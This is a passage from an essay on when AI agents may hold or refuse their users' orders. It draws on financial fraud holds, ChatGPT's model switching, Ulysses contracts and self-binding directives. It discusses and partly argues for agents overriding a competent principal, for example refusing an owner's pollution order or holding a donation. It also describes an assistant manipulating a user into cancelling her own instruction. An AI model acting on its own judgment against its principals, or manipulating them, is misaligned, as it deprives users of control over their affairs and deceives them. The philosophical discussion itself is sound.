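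The final proposal allowed a longer speed bump. FINRA (2026) reported in August that it had asked the SEC to approve one of up to 10 business days, along with the 145-day limit for older and impaired clients. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* quotes the president of the American Securities Association, an industry group, who had objected to the January proposals. He wanted firms to be able to act on warning signs without forcing "months-long freezes" on customers who had done nothing wrong.

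### The British rule on suspicious payments

Banks in the United Kingdom normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that, since 30 October 2024, they have been able to delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and if they need more time to make enquiries with the customer or a third party.

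The government's draft of the rule, *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024*, limits the delay to the time the bank needs to find out whether it should make the payment. The delay must end, at the latest, by the close of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order. This is close to what soft paternalism requires, since the delay must end once the bank has its answer.

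Banks must also tell customers about the delay and how to unblock the payment, according to MoneyWeek's *Banks given additional 72 hours to investigate suspicious payments*. They must compensate customers for any resulting interest or late-payment fees, so they pay for at least part of the harm when they are wrong. A company that had to compensate Mara for losing her matching donation would have a good reason to check the deadline first.

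The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published guidance on these delays in November 2024. Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud* lists signs that banks should consider, including large or out-of-character payments, customers who may be especially vulnerable to scams, and suspicious recipient accounts.

Under this rule, the size of Mara's gift and the fact that it is out of character matter only as evidence that someone may have cheated her. If the bank finds that she has just changed her mind, it has no grounds to continue the delay. The American rule also requires suspected exploitation. Neither rule lets a firm hold an order simply because a client's values have changed, so a value-stability check that held orders for that reason would go further than either rule.

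### How little anyone knows about wrongful holds

In a 2020 FINRA survey of its member firms, about 53 per cent of respondents had been unable to resolve a case within 25 business days. FINRA also estimates from the survey that about 28 per cent of firms had cases that took more than 50 days. These figures measure how long investigations take, but not how many of the clients were really victims.

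FINRA accepts that some investors may think a hold restricts their autonomy more than the protection justifies. It adds that clients may miss investment opportunities and that the costs probably rise with the length of the hold, but says it can't estimate them. In terms of asymmetric paternalism, FINRA is proposing longer holds without a figure for C.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) reviews the British government's estimates of what new rules will cost. Its opinion *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) reports that the government expected 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments to raise a potential fraud alert, or 0.04 to 0.24 per cent of all payments. An earlier estimate was 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error.

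An alert may not lead to a delay, and the share of payments that trigger alerts doesn't show how many of those alerts are wrong. The government assumed a split between scams and "false flags", but the committee wanted a clearer explanation of where this assumption came from. It rated the government's plan for monitoring the rule as weak, partly because the plan lacked detail about what data to collect. To learn whether holds mostly stop fraud or mostly annoy customers, a regulator has to count the held payments that turn out to be legitimate.

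Banks may also have a financial reason to delay payments. The government estimated the rule's net benefit at £87.7 million, of which £86.3 million would go to payment firms because they would reimburse fewer victims of fraud. Customers would gain £1.4 million by avoiding the excess of up to £100 that firms can deduct from a reimbursement. A bank that delays a payment to avoid reimbursing the customer may not be acting paternalistically.

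### ChatGPT's switch to another model

A check can also change which model answers a person instead of making her wait. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons longer before answering, whichever model the user had chosen.

Later that month, many users complained that ChatGPT was switching them without notice from GPT-4o, an older model they preferred and often paid to use. They said harmless emotional remarks sometimes triggered the switch, and that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked.

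This interferes with people much less than a hold on their savings does. They still get an answer, and OpenAI is withholding one of its own products, as when Rob refuses to lend Fatima his car. But users had paid for a choice of models, so they have a stronger complaint than Fatima does.

The switch was short, but when it ended didn't depend on whether the user's choice was voluntary. A user could explain that she was well, understood the risks and still wanted GPT-4o, and ChatGPT could switch her to another model again at her next emotional message. If OpenAI kept doing this for her own good after she had made an informed choice, it would be hard paternalism, though mild.

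In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health and would relax those restrictions in most cases, citing a principle of treating adult users like adults. Relaxing a restriction for everyone reduces the number of people it wrongly affects, but it doesn't give an individual a way to show that her choice is voluntary. A visible notice and a button for returning to the model they chose would let most users do that. Someone in acute distress might press the button immediately, so the developers would need a better test for her.

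## Checks agreed in advance and checks that protect other people

Mara's check meets two of Gerald Dworkin's conditions for paternalism, because she never agreed to it and the company wrote it for her sake. If she had agreed to it last year, or if the agent held her order for someone else's protection, it might not be paternalism, though it could still be wrong for other reasons.

### Alice and the fast food

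Carroll and colleagues begin their paper on changing preferences with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food. Alice has tried self-binding, which means arranging in advance for someone or something to resist her later instructions. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the assistant should follow her original preference or respect her autonomy when she asks for the fast food.

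Alice expected to ask for fast food one day, so she told the assistant in advance to refuse, whereas Mara only had an opinion about the movement last year. If the assistant refuses Alice, it is still obeying her earlier instruction, though it is disobeying her most recent one.

Feinberg's view supports the refusal. As Arneson reports it, people may take on commitments and give up almost any of their rights over their own lives, even far into the future. A person's past voluntary choice can therefore rightfully limit her voluntary choices now, because she has authority over her future only where she hasn't already given it up. On this view, the assistant isn't being paternalistic, because Alice consented in advance.

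One difficulty is that nobody else has a stake in the arrangement. Only a lender can let a borrower off a debt, but if Alice's instruction is like a promise to herself, she can let herself off, and she seems to do so when she asks for the food. A defender of self-binding can reply that she wanted protection from exactly this request, and that nobody could bind herself if making the request cancelled the instruction. So Alice should be able to cancel the arrangement, but not simply by asking for the food.

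### The right to change one's mind

Jennifer Radden's *Second thoughts* (1994) is about revoking decisions over one's own future. According to the philosopher Zak Kopeikin, she agrees that the freedom to bind oneself is a central expression of autonomy, but she thinks changing one's mind is one too. If she is right, the assistant can't justify refusing Alice just by saying that refusal respects her autonomy, since ordering the food would too. Kopeikin also cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who gave the definition of paternalism), who holds that a person's present autonomy overrides her earlier autonomy as long as she is competent.

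If Alice's doctor has just told her that the diagnosis was wrong, Feinberg could side with her too, because her original instruction came from a mistake about an important fact and so was less than fully voluntary. But if she has learned nothing new and has simply come to care less about her health and more about enjoying her food, her earlier choice can still bind her on Feinberg's view, but not on Ronald Dworkin's.

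She might also just be hungry after a long shift and expect to regret the meal. She wrote the instruction for evenings like this, but she is still competent when hungry, so under Ronald Dworkin's rule she gets the food.

The assistant can't easily tell tonight which of these has happened, but hunger will pass by tomorrow and a real change of values probably won't. The assistant could therefore refuse tonight's order and let Alice cancel the instruction at any time from tomorrow morning. She would lose very little, since she can ring the restaurant herself, and the assistant wouldn't have to decide whether her earlier or current values are better.

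In the second half of the example, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though the original Alice would have been horrified. If the assistant talked her into cancelling her instruction, the cancellation is poor evidence of what she wants. Developers who offer self-binding therefore shouldn't reward an assistant for persuading people to cancel their instructions.

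### When consent has to be given

Psychiatrists call an arrangement like Alice's a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without going to them. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) discusses patients in Stockholm who come to emergency units and will enter hospital only under compulsion, because they fear they couldn't resist suicidal impulses if they were free to leave.

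Lundahl and her co-authors argue that these contracts are still paternalism, though some people defend them as "self-paternalism" because the patient chose them. Patients with this disorder are usually competent even in a crisis, they argue, so a doctor who later detains one against her will is overriding a competent decision. The doctor also has to use the force, whatever the patient said beforehand. But they allow that such contracts may be acceptable where an illness takes away competence, as mania can.

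Their dispute with Feinberg is about timing. Under Gerald Dworkin's definition, an act is paternalistic only if the person hasn't consented to it, but the definition doesn't specify when the consent must be given. If the consent Mara gave last year is enough, an agent that holds her order under the arrangement she made then isn't a paternalist. If she has to consent at the time of the hold, and she is competent and objects, the agent is a hard paternalist.

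The timing hardly affects the case in which she has become manic. Feinberg would allow a hold because her order isn't voluntary, and Ronald Dworkin's rule protects her present wishes only while she is competent. Advance consent is therefore a much stronger justification for a hold when it covers conditions that make a choice less than voluntary than when it covers changes of opinion.

### What people with bipolar disorder say

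A self-binding directive instructs clinicians to treat someone during a future episode of severe mental illness even if she refuses it at the time. The Netherlands has had a law on such directives since 2008 and updated it in 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

The best evidence on what patients think comes from *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), which used a 2017 survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 respondents with the disorder, 77 per cent thought it a good idea for clinicians to respect a person's care plan even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. Ten per cent thought it a bad idea, and nearly all the rest were unsure.

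The researchers analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 who were in favour, 411 (89 per cent) said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

These respondents wanted to give consent while they were well, but most seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. They weren't asking anyone to hold them to an old opinion after a clear-headed change of mind. The survey therefore supports checking Mara for mania in the stimulator version of her case, but gives almost no support to checking her in the version where she read and reflected.

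They also had experience that Mara lacks. Of the 565, 62 per cent had been in hospital because of their mental health, and about a third had been there under compulsion. Many had been ill and recovered several times, so they could compare the two states and say which they trusted. Mara has changed her mind about the movement once, and she may never return to the old view from which she could thank the agent.

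A minority rejected directives. Of the 65 who gave reasons, 26 said that their thinking when ill could be valid. One enjoyed being manic, felt productive and made important life changes during those periods, and didn't want doctors to stop them. Others worried that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it.

One respondent asked how anyone would know that the person who wrote a directive hadn't been befriended by someone after her money. AI raises the same worry, because a chatbot that had won Mara over to the movement could also persuade her to tell her agent to refuse any later request to stop giving. Self-binding would then keep the manipulation in effect even if she had second thoughts.

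Only 5.61 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and those who gave reasons were mostly white British and well educated. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement.

*Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that 88 per cent wanted to plan their care in advance but 64 per cent had not done so. A company therefore shouldn't assume that customers who have never set up a check don't want one. Interest in self-binding was higher among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services. Someone who would let a trusted doctor overrule her might not give a software company the same power.

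### The patient who could decide only with his stimulator off

A 62-year-old man in the Netherlands became manic three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain to treat severe Parkinson's disease. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgment returned, but his movement symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed, and no setting controlled both problems.

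*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by Leentjens and co-authors, describes a patient who could live in a nursing home without brain stimulation, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent without stimulation, so they relied on what he wanted when it was off. He chose stimulation and entered the ward under a legal commitment order.

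The doctors asked in which state he could make the decision, not which state was more usual for him or which came first. He used his competence to choose a life without it, so designers shouldn't build an agent to assume that a calm Mara would want to be kept calm whatever she had to give up. She may depend on her stimulator to walk, and may decide in advance that walking is worth some reckless generosity.

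This is one case, and philosophers disagree on how to read it. Richter (2026) notes in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that Kraemer took the patient's decision to be less about autonomy than authenticity, while Glannon discussed it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds Kraemer's reading somewhat speculative because it depends on a single patient's testimony.

Competence can't settle the matter if a person is competent in both states. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine Ruth, who has a brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and is willing to have a harder operation to remove the cancer.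 She understands and weighs the facts properly in both states.

Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed. Mara might face the same problem if she were competent under both her old stimulator setting and her new one:

| Approach | What it would mean for Mara | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the usual state** | The setting she normally lives with decides | Her usual setting may change after the decision |
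| **Follow the latest decision** | Today's order decides | She may have spent only hours in her present state |
| **Follow the earliest decision** | Her first answer about the gift decides | She had the least time and information then |
| **Show her the reasons she gave in the other state** | She hears her own earlier case and decides again | She has no neutral state from which to judge |
| **Change the options until both states agree** | She finds a gift she would make under either setting | It may leave her with very little choice |

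The law in England and Wales follows the latest decision, since an earlier competent choice can't bind a patient who is still competent. Meier and D'Sa don't say which decision should prevail, because they think that would require a theory of the authentic self. They mainly want doctors to start checking for such differences between decisions.

Changing the options looks promising for money, which is easier to divide than an operation. If Mara would give $20,000 under her old setting and $120,000 under the new one, the agent can send $20,000 immediately. It could then show her the reasons she stated under the old setting and ask whether she still wants to give the other $100,000. If she is competent and says yes, the agent should send that too. It shouldn't require her to switch back before she can use her own money, because the old setting may bring back serious symptoms.

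### What valid advance consent would need

Mara could validly consent to a check only while she is competent, understands what it does and is free of the influence it is meant to detect. She would also need to specify what triggers the check, so that she can foresee what it will do. She might write, "If my stimulator setting has changed in the past 14 days, hold any gift above $20,000 for up to three days and ask my clinic whether I am manic." If she only asked the agent to protect her from sudden changes in her values, she would be leaving it to decide which changes were suspect.

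The philosopher Jonathan Parry offers one reason for being this strict. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises his view that people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. If someone lends you her car to go shopping, you can't assume you may take it on holiday. Likewise, Mara's agreement to a check for mania doesn't cover a check on her politics.

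She would need one time limit that ends each hold, after three days in her example, and another that ends the whole arrangement, perhaps after a year, unless she renews it. Renewal would address much of the worry about outdated plans, because she would have to reread her instructions and could change them.

A way to revoke the check is harder to design. If Mara can cancel it with immediate effect, she will do so when manic and send the money, but a check she can never cancel would bind her to her old wishes even after they change. A notice period is a reasonable compromise. If cancellation takes effect after three days, a competent Mara who cancels and orders the gift on Monday will see the money go by Thursday at the latest.

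Three days may be too short to outlast an episode of mania, which can go on for weeks. But if the clinic finds that she is manic, the agent no longer needs to rely on the arrangement, because it has evidence that her order isn't voluntary. That evidence would justify a soft paternalist in holding the order even if she had never signed anything.

If Mara is competent and objects to the hold during the notice period, Feinberg could say that her own choice binds her, while Lundahl and her co-authors could say that the agent is overriding her. The design doesn't resolve this disagreement, but it limits what is at stake to three days.

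The agent should also be wary of requests to lock in a recent enthusiasm. If Mara asks it to refuse any future attempt to stop her donations, it could wait a month and ask her again before putting this into effect. In any case, she should be able to keep her money without giving notice, because she can still donate it later.

### Why accepting the terms of service isn't enough

Mara probably didn't read the company's terms of service, and clicking "I agree" isn't consent to a check she never knew about, though the company might say it is.

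Reading the terms might not help much. A clause saying that the company "may delay or decline instructions for your protection" specifies no trigger or time limit. Mara also can't reject that clause and keep the rest, so accepting the terms shows only that she wanted the agent more than she minded them. A separate setting that is off until she turns it on, with triggers she can edit, would be far better evidence of consent.

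The company could instead argue that any sensible customer would agree to a check if she thought about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument that, since we all know we might become depressed, we would all agree to short interventions to prevent suicide while someone finds out whether we are ill.

That may be a good reason for a brief soft check without someone's consent, but it doesn't mean she consented. It also depends on near-universal agreement. Even among people with bipolar disorder, who have more reason than most to fear their own future decisions, one in ten rejected self-binding. People would surely disagree more about whether an AI should guard their old opinions.

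### When an order would hurt somebody else

Omar runs a chemical company and has always insisted on cleaning its waste before it enters the river, which supplies drinking water to five thousand people downstream. After months of talking to a chatbot, he orders his AI agent to shut down the treatment plant, which would save $2 million a year.

If the agent refuses Omar's order for other people's sake, it isn't being paternalistic towards him. As Arneson explains, a right against paternalism rules out interference for the person's own good, so it doesn't protect Omar when others who haven't consented would bear the harm. The agent's justification for refusing is instead that the order would wrongfully harm them.

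That justification has little to do with the stability of Omar's values, since the agent would have just as much reason to refuse if he had always wanted to poison the river. A value-stability check would allow a lifelong polluter to keep polluting, but would stop a polluter who suddenly repented from ordering an expensive filter. A check meant to protect others should test whether the order would cause harm and whether the person has the authority to give it. A sudden change still matters, because it may mean that someone is blackmailing Omar or has stolen his password.

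The check also has to end differently. A soft check on Mara's gift ends when she gives a clear and informed "yes", because the money is hers. Omar's "yes" doesn't protect the people downstream, however clear it is, so the agent should wait for someone entitled to decide what may go into the river, such as an environmental regulator.

Checks on officials need more care, because almost everything officials do affects other people. Suppose a minister promised to build a motorway, then read the evidence and decided to cancel it. The change is abrupt and will leave some people worse off. But if her AI agent resists because the order doesn't fit her past, the private company behind the agent is obstructing a lawful decision by someone who answers to voters. The agent should check for whatever the law requires, perhaps a second signature or a public consultation, and carry out the order if those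 requirements are met.

Protecting other people can be paternalistic towards them if they have consented to the risk. Gerald Dworkin's example is a ban on making cigarettes, which interferes with manufacturers for the sake of smokers, even those who know the risks and have consented to them. He calls this impure paternalism, because the law restricts more people than it protects. A ban on polluting the air isn't paternalistic in this way, because the people who breathe the air haven't consented to the pollution. If Omar's agent refused to sell a risky product to customers who fully understood the risk, it would be treating them paternalistically. Protecting the people downstream would not be paternalistic, because they haven't agreed to the risk.

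### Mixed motives and the fear of lawsuits

Many checks will have more than one purpose. Suppose Mara has a daughter who depends on her, and the company says it holds large gifts to protect both of them. Such mixed purposes are the difficulty Gerald Dworkin saw in the words "only because" in his definition of paternalism. He also raises the case of a legislature that passes a law for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have justified it.

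Asking how much of the check each reason supports makes more sense than taking "only" literally, which would let a company escape the charge of paternalism by adding any second reason.

Arneson discusses laws that make people wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg wanted to accept such a law without accepting hard paternalism, so he looked for other reasons for it. Some walkers would put on dull clothes without thinking of the danger, public hospitals would have to pay for the injured, and hunters would suffer if they shot someone. Arneson imagines a place where every walker knows the risk and has insurance, and the hunters feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is sensible there, which suggests to him that the main reason for it was the walkers' own good. One can reject his verdict on the law and still use his method of imagining the other reasons away and asking whether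 the law still seems justified.

Mara has $200,000. If her daughter needs $100,000 of it, a gift of $120,000 leaves her daughter $20,000 short. Concern for the daughter might justify questioning that $20,000 of the gift, but it can't explain a hold on the other $100,000. If the company would hold the whole gift even when the daughter had plenty of her own money, it isn't holding the gift for her sake.

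The company may be holding the gift because a customer who regrets it could sue the company for sending it. A hold meant to avoid lawsuits is no more paternalistic than one meant to avoid fraud losses, and it doesn't protect her daughter or anyone else outside the company. Calling such a hold "a measure for your protection" would be untrue.

A company's motive affects how it designs a check as well as how the check is classified. Lundahl and her co-authors note that clinicians with a Ulysses contract may be liable whether or not they act on it. A company could also face claims both for sending money and for failing to send it, and if it cares only about lawsuits, it will choose whichever is cheaper. If courts began to award large damages for lost matching donations, it would hold fewer gifts, even though its customers would be just as likely to be manic.

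Lawmakers may have created the liability to protect customers, in which case the company's self-interest can serve a good purpose. But to show that it does, one has to look at whom the holds actually help. A company that fears being sued can stop offering large transfers, as long as it hands Mara control of her account, but it has no right to keep her savings frozen for its own safety.

### Who has standing to run a check

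Someone can have a good reason for a check and still be the wrong party to impose it. For example, your neighbour may be right that you spend too much, but that doesn't entitle him to hide your bank card.

Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that the state has an advantage over individuals here. A seatbelt law, for example, applies to everyone and so implies nothing about any particular driver's judgment. Turner compares two letters from an anonymous busybody, each enclosing a free ticket to a nature park. In one, she says that people in general don't appreciate nature and that she is posting tickets through doors at random. In the other, she says she knows you and has noticed that you don't appreciate it. Turner finds the second letter far more objectionable because it exposes you to the scrutiny of someone who has judged you personally.

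The philosopher Jonathan Quong takes nearly the opposite view, that a friend's paternalism is easier to justify than the state's because a friend acts on detailed knowledge of you. Turner replies that the friendship itself, with its mutual understanding, helps, and that knowledge without friendship makes paternalism worse.

If Turner is right, a value-stability check has the same fault as the second letter, because it uses what Mara said last year to question what she wants today, without the friendship that might excuse this.

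A company could restore some distance by treating everyone alike, such as by placing a one-day hold on every gift above $10,000. But a general rule stops many more people who have nothing wrong with them. In the earlier example of 10,000 large orders, the targeted check stopped 1,160 people, while a general hold would stop all 10,000. So general rules are best kept for very light measures, such as asking customers whether they know they can't get the money back.

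Turner's argument also doesn't fully apply to companies. He is writing about governments, and he thinks even they lose the advantage of distance if citizens suspect that officials look down on them. Voters can remove a government that treats them with contempt, while Mara can at most move her savings elsewhere, and only if the agent allows it.

On Parry's view, the standing to make a more personal check would come from Mara herself. If she controls how others may act for her good, she can give that power to whomever she trusts and limit it as she likes. She might let her sister decide whether she seems manic, but not whether her new politics are sensible. The company would then only hold the money, and her sister or her clinic would decide when to release it. In Omar's case, special standing belongs to the people who drink the water and the public bodies that act for them, not to his earlier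 self or the developer.

Standing to intervene matters less in an emergency. Anyone may seize the man at Mill's bridge, because there is no time to find someone better placed. Similarly, if Mara's order arrives at midnight with clear signs of mania, or Omar's plant is about to empty its tanks into the river, the agent may stop the order no matter who built the agent. It should hand the decision to the clinic or the regulator in the morning.
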